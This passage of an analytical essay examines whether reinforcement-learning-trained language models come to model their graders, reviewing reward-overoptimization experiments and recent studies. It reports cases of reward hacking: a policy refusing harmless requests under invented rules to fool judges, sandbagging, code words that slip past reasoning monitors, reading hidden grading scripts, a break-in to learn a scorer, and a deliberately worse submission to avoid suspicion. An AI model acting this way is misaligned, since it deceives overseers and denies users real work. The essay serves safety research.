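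$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.15 \text{ nats}.$$

At least three policies would produce these numbers. One has acquired a habit of writing long answers. Another writes what it believes users want, and believes they want long answers. A third writes what it believes its grader likes, and believes its grader likes long answers. The table gives the share of long answers each would write in training and after one belief changes.

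| What drives the policy | In training | If it comes to believe that users prefer short answers | If it comes to believe that the grader prefers short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Beliefs about users | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Beliefs about the grader | 90% | 90% | 10% |

The three policies write the same outputs during training, but only one is driven by a belief about the grader. When that belief changes, that policy's gold score moves to 0.05 and its KL distance to 0.04 nats, while the other two stay at −0.35 and 1.15 nats. No belief changes during a gold-reward-model experiment, so all the data come from training, and collecting more outputs would not help distinguish the policies.

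Replacing the gold model with human raters would not help, since people who read identical outputs would rate them identically. The difficulty comes from observing the policy only under one constant set of beliefs, and experiments with real human feedback have the same limitation.

Højmark and colleagues describe the same problem. A policy that does what its developers intend can't be distinguished by its behavior from one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the point about motives in general and explains why the difference matters. An AI may exploit flawed rewards because it learned a patchwork of tricks that worked in training, or because it pursues reward as such. Both exploit the same flaws in training. In a new situation, the patchwork probably contains no trick that works,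 whereas a competent pursuer of reward will look for new ways to get it.

This argument covers only the prompts in the experiment, and the three policies might behave differently on a prompt that mentions a grader. It also covers only behavior, so someone who examined the networks' activations might be able to tell the policies apart. Finally, the policies could match exactly at every checkpoint, but the argument doesn't predict that they will. A real policy that began to model its evaluator midway through a run might improve its proxy score abruptly. A sudden jump in an otherwise smooth curve would therefore be some evidence of evaluator modeling, but not proof, because a policy could produce the same jump by discovering a habit that raises its proxy score especially well.

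### Does PPO build a model of the grader into the policy?

One might object that any policy optimized against a reward model must contain a model of it. There is a precise version of this objection. Suppose that training includes a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ and runs until no further improvement is possible. The resulting policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right),$$

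where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the proxy score gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so anyone who can compute the probabilities under both policies can work out which of two answers the proxy scores higher, and by how much. In this sense, the optimized policy and its starting point together contain the whole reward model.

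Gao and colleagues use a related idea to suggest why their larger policy overoptimized no more than the smaller one. In this view, RLHF is a form of Bayesian inference in which the initial policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence. They hypothesize that a larger policy may have a better prior, in that it imitates the human demonstrations more accurately, without being better at pursuing the proxy. Most of their runs had no penalty and none reached the theoretical optimum, so the formula would not recover their proxies exactly. But a heavily optimized policy must still contain some information about the proxy, including about the outputs the proxy overrates.

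The objection thus plausibly establishes representation, at least if information spread over all the policy's probabilities counts. Manheim's remark that a system may model its opponent implicitly would support counting it. But the objection does not establish dependence. In the invented case, the log ratio is 1.50 for long answers and −2.08 for short ones, a difference of 3.58. With $\lambda = 0.28$, the formula returns the correct difference of 1 between the proxy's scores. It works equally well for all three policies, including the one that has only a habit and would keep writing long answers whatever it came to believe about its grader. If this counted as evaluator modeling, the term would apply to every successful training run, which "fit" already covers.

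Turner's account of reinforcement explains how a policy can end up with nothing but habits that suit its grader. He argues that trained policies will not become "reward optimizers," which would reliably choose reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. But a policy can model its evaluator without having that preference. A commenter on Turner's follow-up post, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, describes an intermediate case. The commenter thinks that OpenAI's o3 wants to "solve the task" and probably would not seize control of its own reward signal if it could, but that what it treats as the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, and can include tampering with the tests. If its idea of the task depends on its beliefs about what will pass, such a model meets the definition of evaluator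 modeling without being a reward optimizer.

The main reply to Turner is that a training method that uses reward only as a multiplier can still produce a network that tracks reward and adapts to it, as the network with a reward history does in the slot-machine example. How PPO works is therefore weak evidence of what the policies it trains will do. This reply is correct, so Turner's argument does not show that PPO could never produce evaluator modeling. But the adaptive network saw its past rewards and trained while they changed. In the gold-reward-model design, the grader is constant and the policy cannot see its score, and under those conditions the network in the slot-machine example would also learn a habit instead of adapting to reward.

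### What a pretrained policy brings with it

Turner's argument originally also assumed that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward for training to reinforce. When asked why the agent would not think "if putting trash away will lead to reward," he answered that one might as well ask why it would not think about the wall turning blue. Language models undermine this assumption. In a note he added to the essay in 2025, Turner says he had not understood how pretraining makes thoughts about reward available from the start, and that RLHF "may well reinforce such thoughts."

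Every policy in the gold-reward-model experiments begins as a pretrained language model, so this concession applies to all of them. In the toy model's terms, $p$ need not start at zero, though it was probably tiny for the original policies. GPT-3 dates from 2020, three years after Christiano and colleagues published their paper on training agents from human comparisons, so its training text may have included a little about the method but cannot have included the discussion that followed the release of assistants built with RLHF. The Qwen3 policies in the 2026 studies presumably learned from a great deal of that discussion.

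Even a policy that has learned about RLHF may not use that knowledge. A request for a short story contains nothing to suggest a grader, and Højmark and colleagues allow for this by treating reward-seeking as a property that varies with the kind of task. To find out whether a recent policy takes its grader into account when asked for a story, one would have to change what the policy believes about the grader and see whether the stories change. The gold-reward-model studies did not run this test.

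### Which part of "cannot" is strict

"Cannot" is logically justified only for a few narrow claims. Best-of-n cannot give a policy a model of its grader that it lacked before. A policy that can only write replies for a fixed proxy to score cannot inspect or alter that proxy. And researchers cannot tell from a curve of gold score against KL distance whether the policy models its evaluator, no matter how capable the policy is or how many outputs they score.

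The stronger claim, that evaluator modeling could not have occurred at all, depends on which policy models were used. It is plausible for GPT-3-type policies, which knew little about graders and reasoned poorly without writing out their reasoning. But the experimental design would not stop a policy that already had beliefs about what graders reward from writing to suit them. Such a policy could produce the same smooth curve as one without such beliefs, so a curve that keeps its shape with a newer policy is no evidence that the newer policy ignores its grader.

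## What changes when the policies and judges are stronger?

In 2026, Liu and colleagues repeated the gold-reward-model experiment with much stronger models. When the training judge scored outputs without reasoning first, the gold score rose and then fell, as it had in 2022. When the training judge had learned to reason the way the gold judge does, the gold score kept rising until the end of training. Liu and colleagues then read the outputs of one of the most successful policies and found that it had stopped answering its users and was producing text that persuaded judges to give it high scores.

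### How the judges and policies were built

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. Liu and colleagues chose it partly because they could read and reuse its reasoning. The judge received an instruction and one candidate output, and returned a whole number from 0 to 9. Policies in a preliminary study had written outputs crafted to obtain a high score, so Liu and colleagues marked in the judge's prompt where the candidate output began and ended, and instructed the judge to treat any such output as very poor.

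The gold judge scored about 164,000 outputs from a range of language models. Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models of 1.7B to 14B parameters to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to return a score immediately. The reasoning judges, which went up to 8B, first learned through distillation to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for accuracy, with a reward of $1 - (\hat{s}-s)^2/81$ for a judge that returned $\hat{s}$ where the gold judge had given $s$. This second stage mainly reduced malformed replies, from 5–10% of the total to under 1%.

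The policies, an 8B Llama model and two smaller Qwen models, answer without writing out any reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained them for up to 1,200 steps with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO. In GRPO, the policy writes several outputs for the same prompt, here eight, and the update depends on how each output's score $r_i$ compares with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

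An output with a positive $A_i$ becomes more likely, even if all eight outputs are bad. Both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policy's outputs on 1,000 held-out prompts at intervals during training.

### Similar judges, opposite results

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from those judges. Their gold scores peaked and then fell, regardless of the judge's size. Larger judges gave higher peaks and later declines, much as larger proxies had in the original experiment. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of KL penalty with the 14B judge, and the gold score fell under all of them.

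Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also came close to the maximum, but their gold scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. With a 1.7B reasoning judge, the gold score still declined, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

One possible explanation for the reasoning judges' success is that they imitated the gold judge more accurately. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the gold judge on 738 ordinary outputs using Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

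| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, given scoring criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| Reasoning, 4B, trained without distillation | 85.1 | Rises, then falls |
| Reasoning, 8B, trained without distillation | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
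| Reasoning, 8B, distilled from brief reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Falls after an early gain |
| Reasoning, 8B, distilled from medium-length reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better than with brief reasoning, on average worse than with long |
| Reasoning, 4B, distilled from long reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, distilled from long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

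The judges' accuracy does not explain the pattern. The 14B judge with written criteria agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the best reasoning judge did, but policies trained against it still overoptimized. The two 4B reasoning judges differ in accuracy by less than one point but led to opposite results. The judges that led to the lasting rise in gold score had all learned from long samples of the gold judge's reasoning. Reasoning alone was not enough, since the gold score improved only a little when Liu and colleagues used the original Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without training it on the gold judge's verdicts.

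### What the successful policy wrote

Liu and colleagues inspected over 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. Given a harmless request, such as one for a short essay on personal habits, the policy refuses, citing a platform rule that forbids the task. It then writes a line implying that the reply has ended, followed by what looks like an assessment of the refusal as correct and well explained. Next it makes up the text of this rule, which prohibits exactly what the user asked for, and repeats that the refusal was right.

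In Liu and colleagues' published example, the gold judge treats the invented rule as real in its reasoning, identifies nothing adversarial in the output and scores it 9. They rewrote the judge's prompt several times, eventually targeting this specific pattern, but the judge still did not detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which a judge model, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. On creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. On hard prompts, which include software engineering and mathematics, it scored 39.1%, which is still high for a model of its size. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which is almost nine times as large, scored 8.2% on the same prompts.

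Liu and colleagues trained another Llama policy with an 8B reasoning judge that compares two outputs instead of scoring one. This policy reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Among other tricks, it invented extra requirements, presented them as part of the user's request and satisfied them, so that the competing answer seemed to have ignored them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine. The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark than the first Llama policy, and Liu and colleagues suspect the starting model explains the difference.

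### A deceived gold judge leaves no trace in the curve

Write $r$ for the training judge's score, $g$ for the gold score and $h$ for the score a careful person would give. The full gap between what the policy is trained on and what people want is

$$\mathbb{E}[r-h] = \mathbb{E}[r-g] + \mathbb{E}[g-h].$$

A gold-reward-model experiment measures only the first term on the right. Suppose the training judge scores two policies' outputs at 9 and a person scores them at 2, while the gold judge scores the first policy's outputs at 2 and the second's at 9. The experiment records a gap of 7 for the first policy and none for the second, so the second counts as a success even though both are equally useless to the person.

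Gao and colleagues had warned that the proxy and gold models could share errors, especially when the proxy is nearly as large as the gold model. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, the training judges were far smaller than the gold judge but came to reason like it. They may also have inherited its mistakes, in which case a policy that learned to fool the training judge would also fool the gold judge. Liu and colleagues interpret the result more favorably, concluding that supervising a judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts may be critical to making it effective. But their experiment counts a judge as effective if it raises the gold score, which a judge can do by training the policy to exploit the gold judge's blind spots.

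The gold judge here had written instructions to rate manipulative outputs as very poor, but it gave them top marks, so it can be faulted by its own standards. The 2022 gold model could not be faulted this way, because it was a network that returned a number and had no written criteria for its scores to violate. The curves plot the gold judge's scores and so don't show the violation, which Liu and colleagues found only because they read the outputs.

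In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with a rubric, or list of criteria for a good answer. A training judge decided which criteria each answer met. A panel of three models from different developers then checked the same answers. The researchers describe this panel as a stronger reference but not as ground truth. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

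With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, the model that Liu and colleagues used as gold, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and 19% and 28% in science. An experiment that defined gpt-oss-120b as the truth would have counted all those rejected criteria as real progress.

Mahmoud and colleagues also asked strong judges to compare answers without a rubric. These judges preferred the original model, while judges with the rubric preferred the trained one. This happened even when the stronger judge had been used for training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The panel's rubric scores would not have revealed this, so adding judges helps only if they do not all apply the same criteria.

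### Was the Llama policy modeling its judge?

The Llama policy's text gives some reason to think it was modeling its evaluator. Its replies included their own favorable assessments, which are useful only if someone is assessing the reply, whereas a good essay can please a user as well as a judge. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which compares answers in pairs and saw a different kind of prompt, so it does not depend on the quirks of one small judge. The gold score also climbed steeply after hundreds of steps of slow progress, as it might if the policy had begun to act on new knowledge about how its outputs were scored.

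But all of this is about how well the outputs fit what judges reward. The policy received no information about its judge and wrote no reasoning before it answered. A language model's training text contains many refusals, platform rules and graded answers, and reinforcement can combine such material into whatever earns a high score, so a policy can produce a sentence addressed to a judge without having a belief about the judge.

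Success against GPT-4.1 may be better evidence about judges than about the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In about 36% of cases the answer met only part of the criterion, in 35% the judge credited something missing from the answer, and in 29% it accepted a loose match. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, in almost the same proportions. If judges share weaknesses to this extent, an output optimized to fool one judge will often fool another, whatever the policy represents.

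Mahmoud and colleagues also repeated the medical experiment with policies of 14B and 32B parameters. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of wrongly credited criteria started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. If exploiting the judge depended on understanding it, one might expect the larger policies to exploit it more, although the difference might appear only in models larger than these.

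The slow discovery is harder to interpret. A policy that already expected judges to believe an invented rule could have used one from the first step, yet the Llama policy's gold score did not climb steeply until at least 700 steps into training. The policy might have been learning about its judge then, or it might have taken that long to find, by chance, a combination that worked.

An experiment with planted flaws supports the second explanation. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias by adding 0.5 to its score whenever an output had a certain feature, such as particular words or explicit self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on eight combinations of bias and task. On an instruction-following task, the policy began to exploit the bias toward certain words at step 116 and the bias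 toward self-praise only at step 478. In two of the eight combinations, it never learned to exploit the bias. The same model praised itself in 95% of trials when the prompt asked it to, so lack of ability does not explain the delay in exploiting the self-praise bias.

The delay correlated with how the feature was related to success in the first 60 steps. The odds of finding self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, so ordinary training was, if anything, making it less common. The odds of finding the favored words were slightly higher in successful answers, so training made them more common, along with everything else in those answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues observed this relation in only six runs, and they offer the explanation as a possibility. Still, there would have been little reason for a delay if the policy had predicted that judges would like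 self-praise.

### Which flaws does training find first?

A policy that could accurately predict its judge would produce whatever the judge accepts most readily. A policy that learns only by reinforcement can exploit a flaw only after triggering it by chance, so it should first find the flaws it already triggers fairly often. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports an experiment that distinguishes these two expectations, although its aim was not to study evaluator modeling.

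Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A judge model compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded whether the answers were correct. Persuasive wording could not make the checker accept a wrong answer, as it could with a gold judge. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that judge models are known to accept, including a single opening brace, the words "Thought process:" alone, an unsupported claim of correctness and a fake system message.

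Before training, they measured how often the judge accepted each pattern on 471 problems, and how often the policy produced it in 4,000 samples. The product of the two rates, multiplied by the 256 responses in each training step, gives the number of times per step that the pattern should earn a reward. They call this the pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times P(\text{policy writes it}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it}).$$

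On its own, the policy wrote one of these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore first finetuned it on its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. They rotated the patterns' shares across three starting policies, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third.

The 36 main training runs lasted 300 steps each and used seven judges. A pattern counted as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to be exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only 2.

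In the main runs, the patterns had replaced about a quarter of the finetuning examples, so Lyu and colleagues added six runs with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions of which pattern the policy would exploit first. In one run, the judge accepted 90% of answers that claimed to follow from certain theorems and 61% of answers that claimed an advanced method had confirmed them. But the policy wrote the second kind 2.1% of the time and the first only 0.6%, so the second had the higher exposure (3.3 versus 1.35), and the policy exploited it first, at step 60. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six runs, and each onset fell within a range of steps that Lyu and colleagues had recorded in advance. In another four runs, they made the judge reject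 one pattern by rule, and exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of them.

The timing also fits an account based on chance and reinforcement. In the main runs, exploitation began at roughly step 280 divided by the exposure, as expected if a pattern must be rewarded a certain number of times to take hold. The first patterns to take hold had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times.

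Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, and the GRPO formula explains why it would be more likely there. If the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of a group of eight responses, each accepted response has

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

The judges exploited by the policies accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems early in training, which makes $A$ about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted nearly two thirds, which makes $A$ about 0.7. A worthless answer that the judge accepts therefore moves the policy much further when the judge rejects most of the other responses.

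In six runs, a second pattern rose later, and the judge accepted it more often than the first. Training can thus move toward the judge's worst flaw in stages without anything predicting where that flaw is. Something similar could have produced the late, steep rise that Liu and colleagues saw. However, their judges gave graded scores, which would also have let training reinforce the refusal, the self-assessment and the invented rule separately.

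Text that seems to be written for a judge is poor evidence that the policy is modeling a judge. The researchers had put both a lone brace, which addresses nobody, and a fake system message, which addresses the grader, into the policy's training data. The same product of two rates ranked both patterns, regardless of whether they looked like attempts at manipulation.

These results come from a single small policy, one kind of problem and patterns that researchers had planted. Without planting, Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in 300 steps, so they did not observe how a policy starts writing such text on its own. A larger policy might also find flaws outside the 14 families. Exposure also takes the policy's initial habits as given. If a stronger policy sometimes tailored its text to its judge because of what it believed about judges, that would appear in the formula as a higher rate of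 writing the pattern, and exposure would predict the outcome just as well. The study therefore shows that evaluator modeling isn't needed to explain the Llama policy's outputs, but it doesn't show that evaluator modeling was absent.

### Can a policy predict its grader's verdict?

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of which reproduce real regulations as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, writes a plan for doing well under the rules. A simulator based on Gemini 3 Flash translates the plan into actions, works out their consequences and calculates a score. The policy receives the rules and the scoring criteria, which is more information than policies get in gold-reward-model experiments. It does not receive the list of actions or the assumptions that determine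 their consequences. Over training, it rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that later amendments had closed.

A policy that exploits quirks of the simulator can look much like one that exploits the rules. To tell them apart, Liu, Mou and colleagues collected 441 pairs of plans from the 32 historical systems. The plans in each pair came from the same prompt and the same stage of training, but only one had earned a positive score. They showed each pair to the policy model once in each order and asked which plan the scoring system would rate higher.

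The model was right in 53.7% of the 882 calls. It was right 66.0% of the time when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it chose the first plan in about 62% of calls. If the calls were independent, chance would produce an overall accuracy at least this far from 50% about 3% of the time. But every pair appears twice and many share a system of rules, so the overall accuracy is at most weak evidence that the model could anticipate the simulator.

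Liu, Mou and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy's strategies target the rules rather than the simulator's preferences. That does not follow, because training can reinforce whatever a simulator overrates, even if the policy could not have predicted it. The test is better evidence about evaluator modeling, since a policy that cannot predict which plan will score higher probably has no usable representation of its grader.

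Even so, the test has several weaknesses. It relies on a prediction in words, but a policy's outputs may depend on information it cannot report. The scores also depend on hidden assumptions about consequences, so a model could have an accurate general picture of graders and still mispredict the scores. Finally, Liu, Mou and colleagues refer to the model they questioned only as "the policy LLM", which could mean the version before or after training.

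The Llama policy that learned to invent rules would be a more revealing subject, because its outputs suit judges so well. If it could not predict that a judge would score a refusal higher with the invented rule than without it, the case for evaluator modeling would be much weaker. If it could, that would be evidence that it represents how the judge scores, but we would still need to find out whether its outputs depend on that representation.

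## What evidence is there that current models reason about their graders?

The Llama policy that fooled its judges answered without writing any reasoning, so its outputs were the only evidence of how it worked. Many recent models reason in writing before they act. During training, some speculate about who will score their work and what the scorer can check, and some look for the grading code. Researchers have also found signs of grader awareness in the internal activity of models that wrote nothing about a grader. These findings make it very likely that current models sometimes represent their graders, but they provide less evidence about how much the models' behavior depends on those representations.

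### What o3 wrote during training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tested checkpoints from the part of the reinforcement-learning run behind OpenAI's o3 that trained the model's capabilities, before any safety training. The capability tests were hard engineering tasks. The alignment tests put the model in an invented situation where it could do something its developers would not want, such as falsify a log, and recorded whether it did.

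On the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training run did not include such tests. On the capability tests, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming, the broader category, rose on both.

The examples are often specific. In the log test, a late checkpoint wrote that a language model might score its reply for believability, or that training might check for certain keywords. On an impossible coding task, it wrote about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. In a third test, it wrote, "we only care about grade for this conversation."

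In the log test, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain why the model mentioned graders more. In a footnote to the version on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the model's ability to tell real transcripts from test transcripts, when asked afterward, did not improve significantly over this period. They suggest that training may have changed how readily the model thinks about evaluation rather than how well it can detect it.

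Incentives also affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. One test consists of science questions and a warning that a score above a certain threshold will block the model's deployment, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose (sandbagging). In a second version, a score below the threshold blocks deployment. The prompt in both versions states that this is an evaluation. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, which rewards a low score. If the model had merely picked up a habit of mentioning evaluations, we would expect an increase in both.

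The counts depend on an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and the model's vocabulary made that reasoning difficult to monitor. Late checkpoints used words such as "watchers," "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for oversight outside the scenario, and noticing this took extensive manual reading. They also wrote "Redwood," the name of an AI safety organization, for almost anything connected with evaluation. A search for "grader" would have missed much of this.

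Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report published with the model's release, describes reasoning similar to that of OpenAI's models. In one task, a user asked the model to schedule a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date and considered how to satisfy such a grader, rather than asking the user what to do. Anthropic says such cases came from relatively early in training and that it saw no clear instances of similar reasoning in the final model. It still found them concerning because they imply that the model at that stage prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding.

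A more telling case comes from a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. On a test of dangerous capabilities, it faced two conflicting requirements. It favored the one that was easier to check, reasoning that a grader would certainly mark a mistake there but probably couldn't verify the other. If that reasoning reflects how the model actually decided, it chose which requirement to sacrifice based on what it believed the grader could check.

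### Better motives, or silence?

The o3 checkpoints had not yet gone through safety training, and the change in metagaming after that training varied by test. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in the log test. On the impossible coding task it hardly changed, going from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the sandbagging test it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the rate of deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

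In the log test, the rate of misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot tell which of two changes produced this apparent success. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for the reasons its developers intended, or it may have learned that graders reward honest logs and stopped writing down that this was its reason. Either change would produce honest logs and few mentions of graders, which are the only things the test records.

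Safety training could plausibly lead to the second outcome. A model that makes a mistake because it misjudged what the grader would reward can fix it by adjusting its guess, which may be a smaller change than adopting new reasons for acting. Deliberately training a model not to write about graders would make matters worse, since the easiest way to comply is to keep reasoning about them without writing it down. For this reason, Schoen and Nitishinskaya want to use the reasoning that models still write down to test other detection methods.

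There is some evidence that models can leave important considerations out of their written reasoning. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must complete a harmful side task without making a monitor that reads its reasoning suspicious. At the highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 mentioned the side task in its reasoning in about 93% of attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, mentioned it in about 21%. Both models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning, so the results show what a model can do under instruction rather than what it does by default.

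Deliberate concealment seems less likely for Opus 4.8. It often failed to follow instructions about how to reason, such as leaving out a certain word, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that it may be less able to disguise its reasoning than other recent models. But a model can reach a conclusion about its grader without writing out the steps, even when it isn't trying to conceal them.

### What models do to find out how they are scored

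A model can aim its actions at the grader without mentioning a grader in its written reasoning. In Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. They therefore took such an action without writing about a grader in at least 7% of transcripts. In up to a third of samples, they searched for the grader or opened its code. The tests were designed to bring out this behavior, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

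In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking example, the user asks for an odd number, but a block of metadata shows that the grader rewards even ones. The model gives an even number. In another, the model finds a hidden grading script that checks for a particular piece of string-handling code, and adds that code to a program that doesn't need it. The grader's criteria conflict with the task in the first case and are irrelevant to it in the second. Both transcripts are better evidence of evaluator modeling than the Llama policy's invented rules, because the models could see information about the grader and their outputs followed it.

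Programmers read tests to learn what their code should do, so opening a test file is not suspicious in itself. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported a more suspicious case in June 2026. According to a summary by Højmark and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent setup.

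METR's August 2026 report concerns an incident in which OpenAI agents, during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Unlike a correct answer, information about the scorer is useful only to an agent that can adapt its work to the scorer. The agents' motive is less certain than the attack itself, because judging it relies partly on what they wrote.

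Models can also act on whether they expect to be checked, rather than on the score alone. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." A policy that simply copied any answers it found would have submitted the perfect solution.

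The agents' behavior shows only what some current models do when they have the means to investigate a grader, not what the same models would do if asked to write a short story. Policies in gold-reward-model experiments have no such means.

### What the activations show

As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can search these for signs that the model is processing a concept, even when the concept is absent from its text. Anthropic used this method on episodes sampled from Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning. According to Højmark and colleagues, it found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of them, including some where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it.

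This finding suggests that a policy can represent a grader without any cue in the prompt and without writing any reasoning about one. That is closely relevant to the gold-reward-model design, where the prompts also don't mention a grader. However, Anthropic presents the results as preliminary and says it does not trust its method to give precise estimates, so the figure is unreliable.

A short calculation shows how far off such a figure can be. Suppose the true share of aware episodes is $t$, and the monitor flags a fraction $s$ of the aware episodes and a fraction $f$ of the others. It will then flag a share

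$$o = s\,t + f\,(1-t).$$

If $o$ is 5%, and the monitor catches 80% of aware episodes and wrongly flags 4% of the rest, $t$ is 1.3%. If it never flags an episode wrongly but misses half of the aware ones, $t$ is 10%. These error rates are invented, but they show that a low false-alarm rate could account for most of the 5%.

Anthropic's earlier card for Mythos Preview also has a section on unverbalized grader awareness in training transcripts. For Claude Fable 5, a newer model, a summary by the website Digital Applied (2026) reports a figure of about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking. This figure is secondhand and comes from unusually tempting tasks, so it is not good evidence of a fivefold increase over Opus 4.8.

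The Fable 5 results matter more for another reason. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, and found that the model represents environments that are easy to exploit differently from those that are hard to exploit. The difference grew over training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. Anthropic then intervened on the representation of the grader by steering. In its usual form, steering adds a multiple of a fixed direction $v$ to the activations $h$ while the model runs:

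$$h' = h - c\,v.$$

Here $v$ is the direction associated with the concept, $c$ sets the strength, and the minus sign means the intervention pushes against the concept. Steering against the grader representation changed the model's behavior and lowered the reward it received in training.

This is the only finding in the system cards from a direct test of whether the model's reward depends on the representation. If the representation had been only a by-product of reading the task, pushing against it should have made little difference to the reward. The reward fell, which suggests that the model had been using the representation to score well.

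But steering results are hard to interpret, because a strong enough push in almost any direction disrupts a model's work, and this alone would lower the reward. The direction may also carry related information, such as how difficult the task is or what a complete answer should contain. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya steered a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 and the released model along directions meant to separate evaluation from deployment, the results were mixed, and in some cases pushing either way removed misaligned actions. If opposite pushes have the same effect, a change in how strongly the model believes it is being evaluated cannot alone explain that effect. A convincing steering result would show that opposite pushes change behavior in opposite directions, and that equally strong pushes along unrelated directions have neither effect.

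### Is the model just reading its prompt well?

A skeptic could read the written evidence as showing nothing unusual. A language model learns to predict text, and predicting text well requires working out where it came from. If a prompt looks like an exam question, a capable model will naturally consider who wrote it and what answer that person had in mind, as people do when they take an exam.

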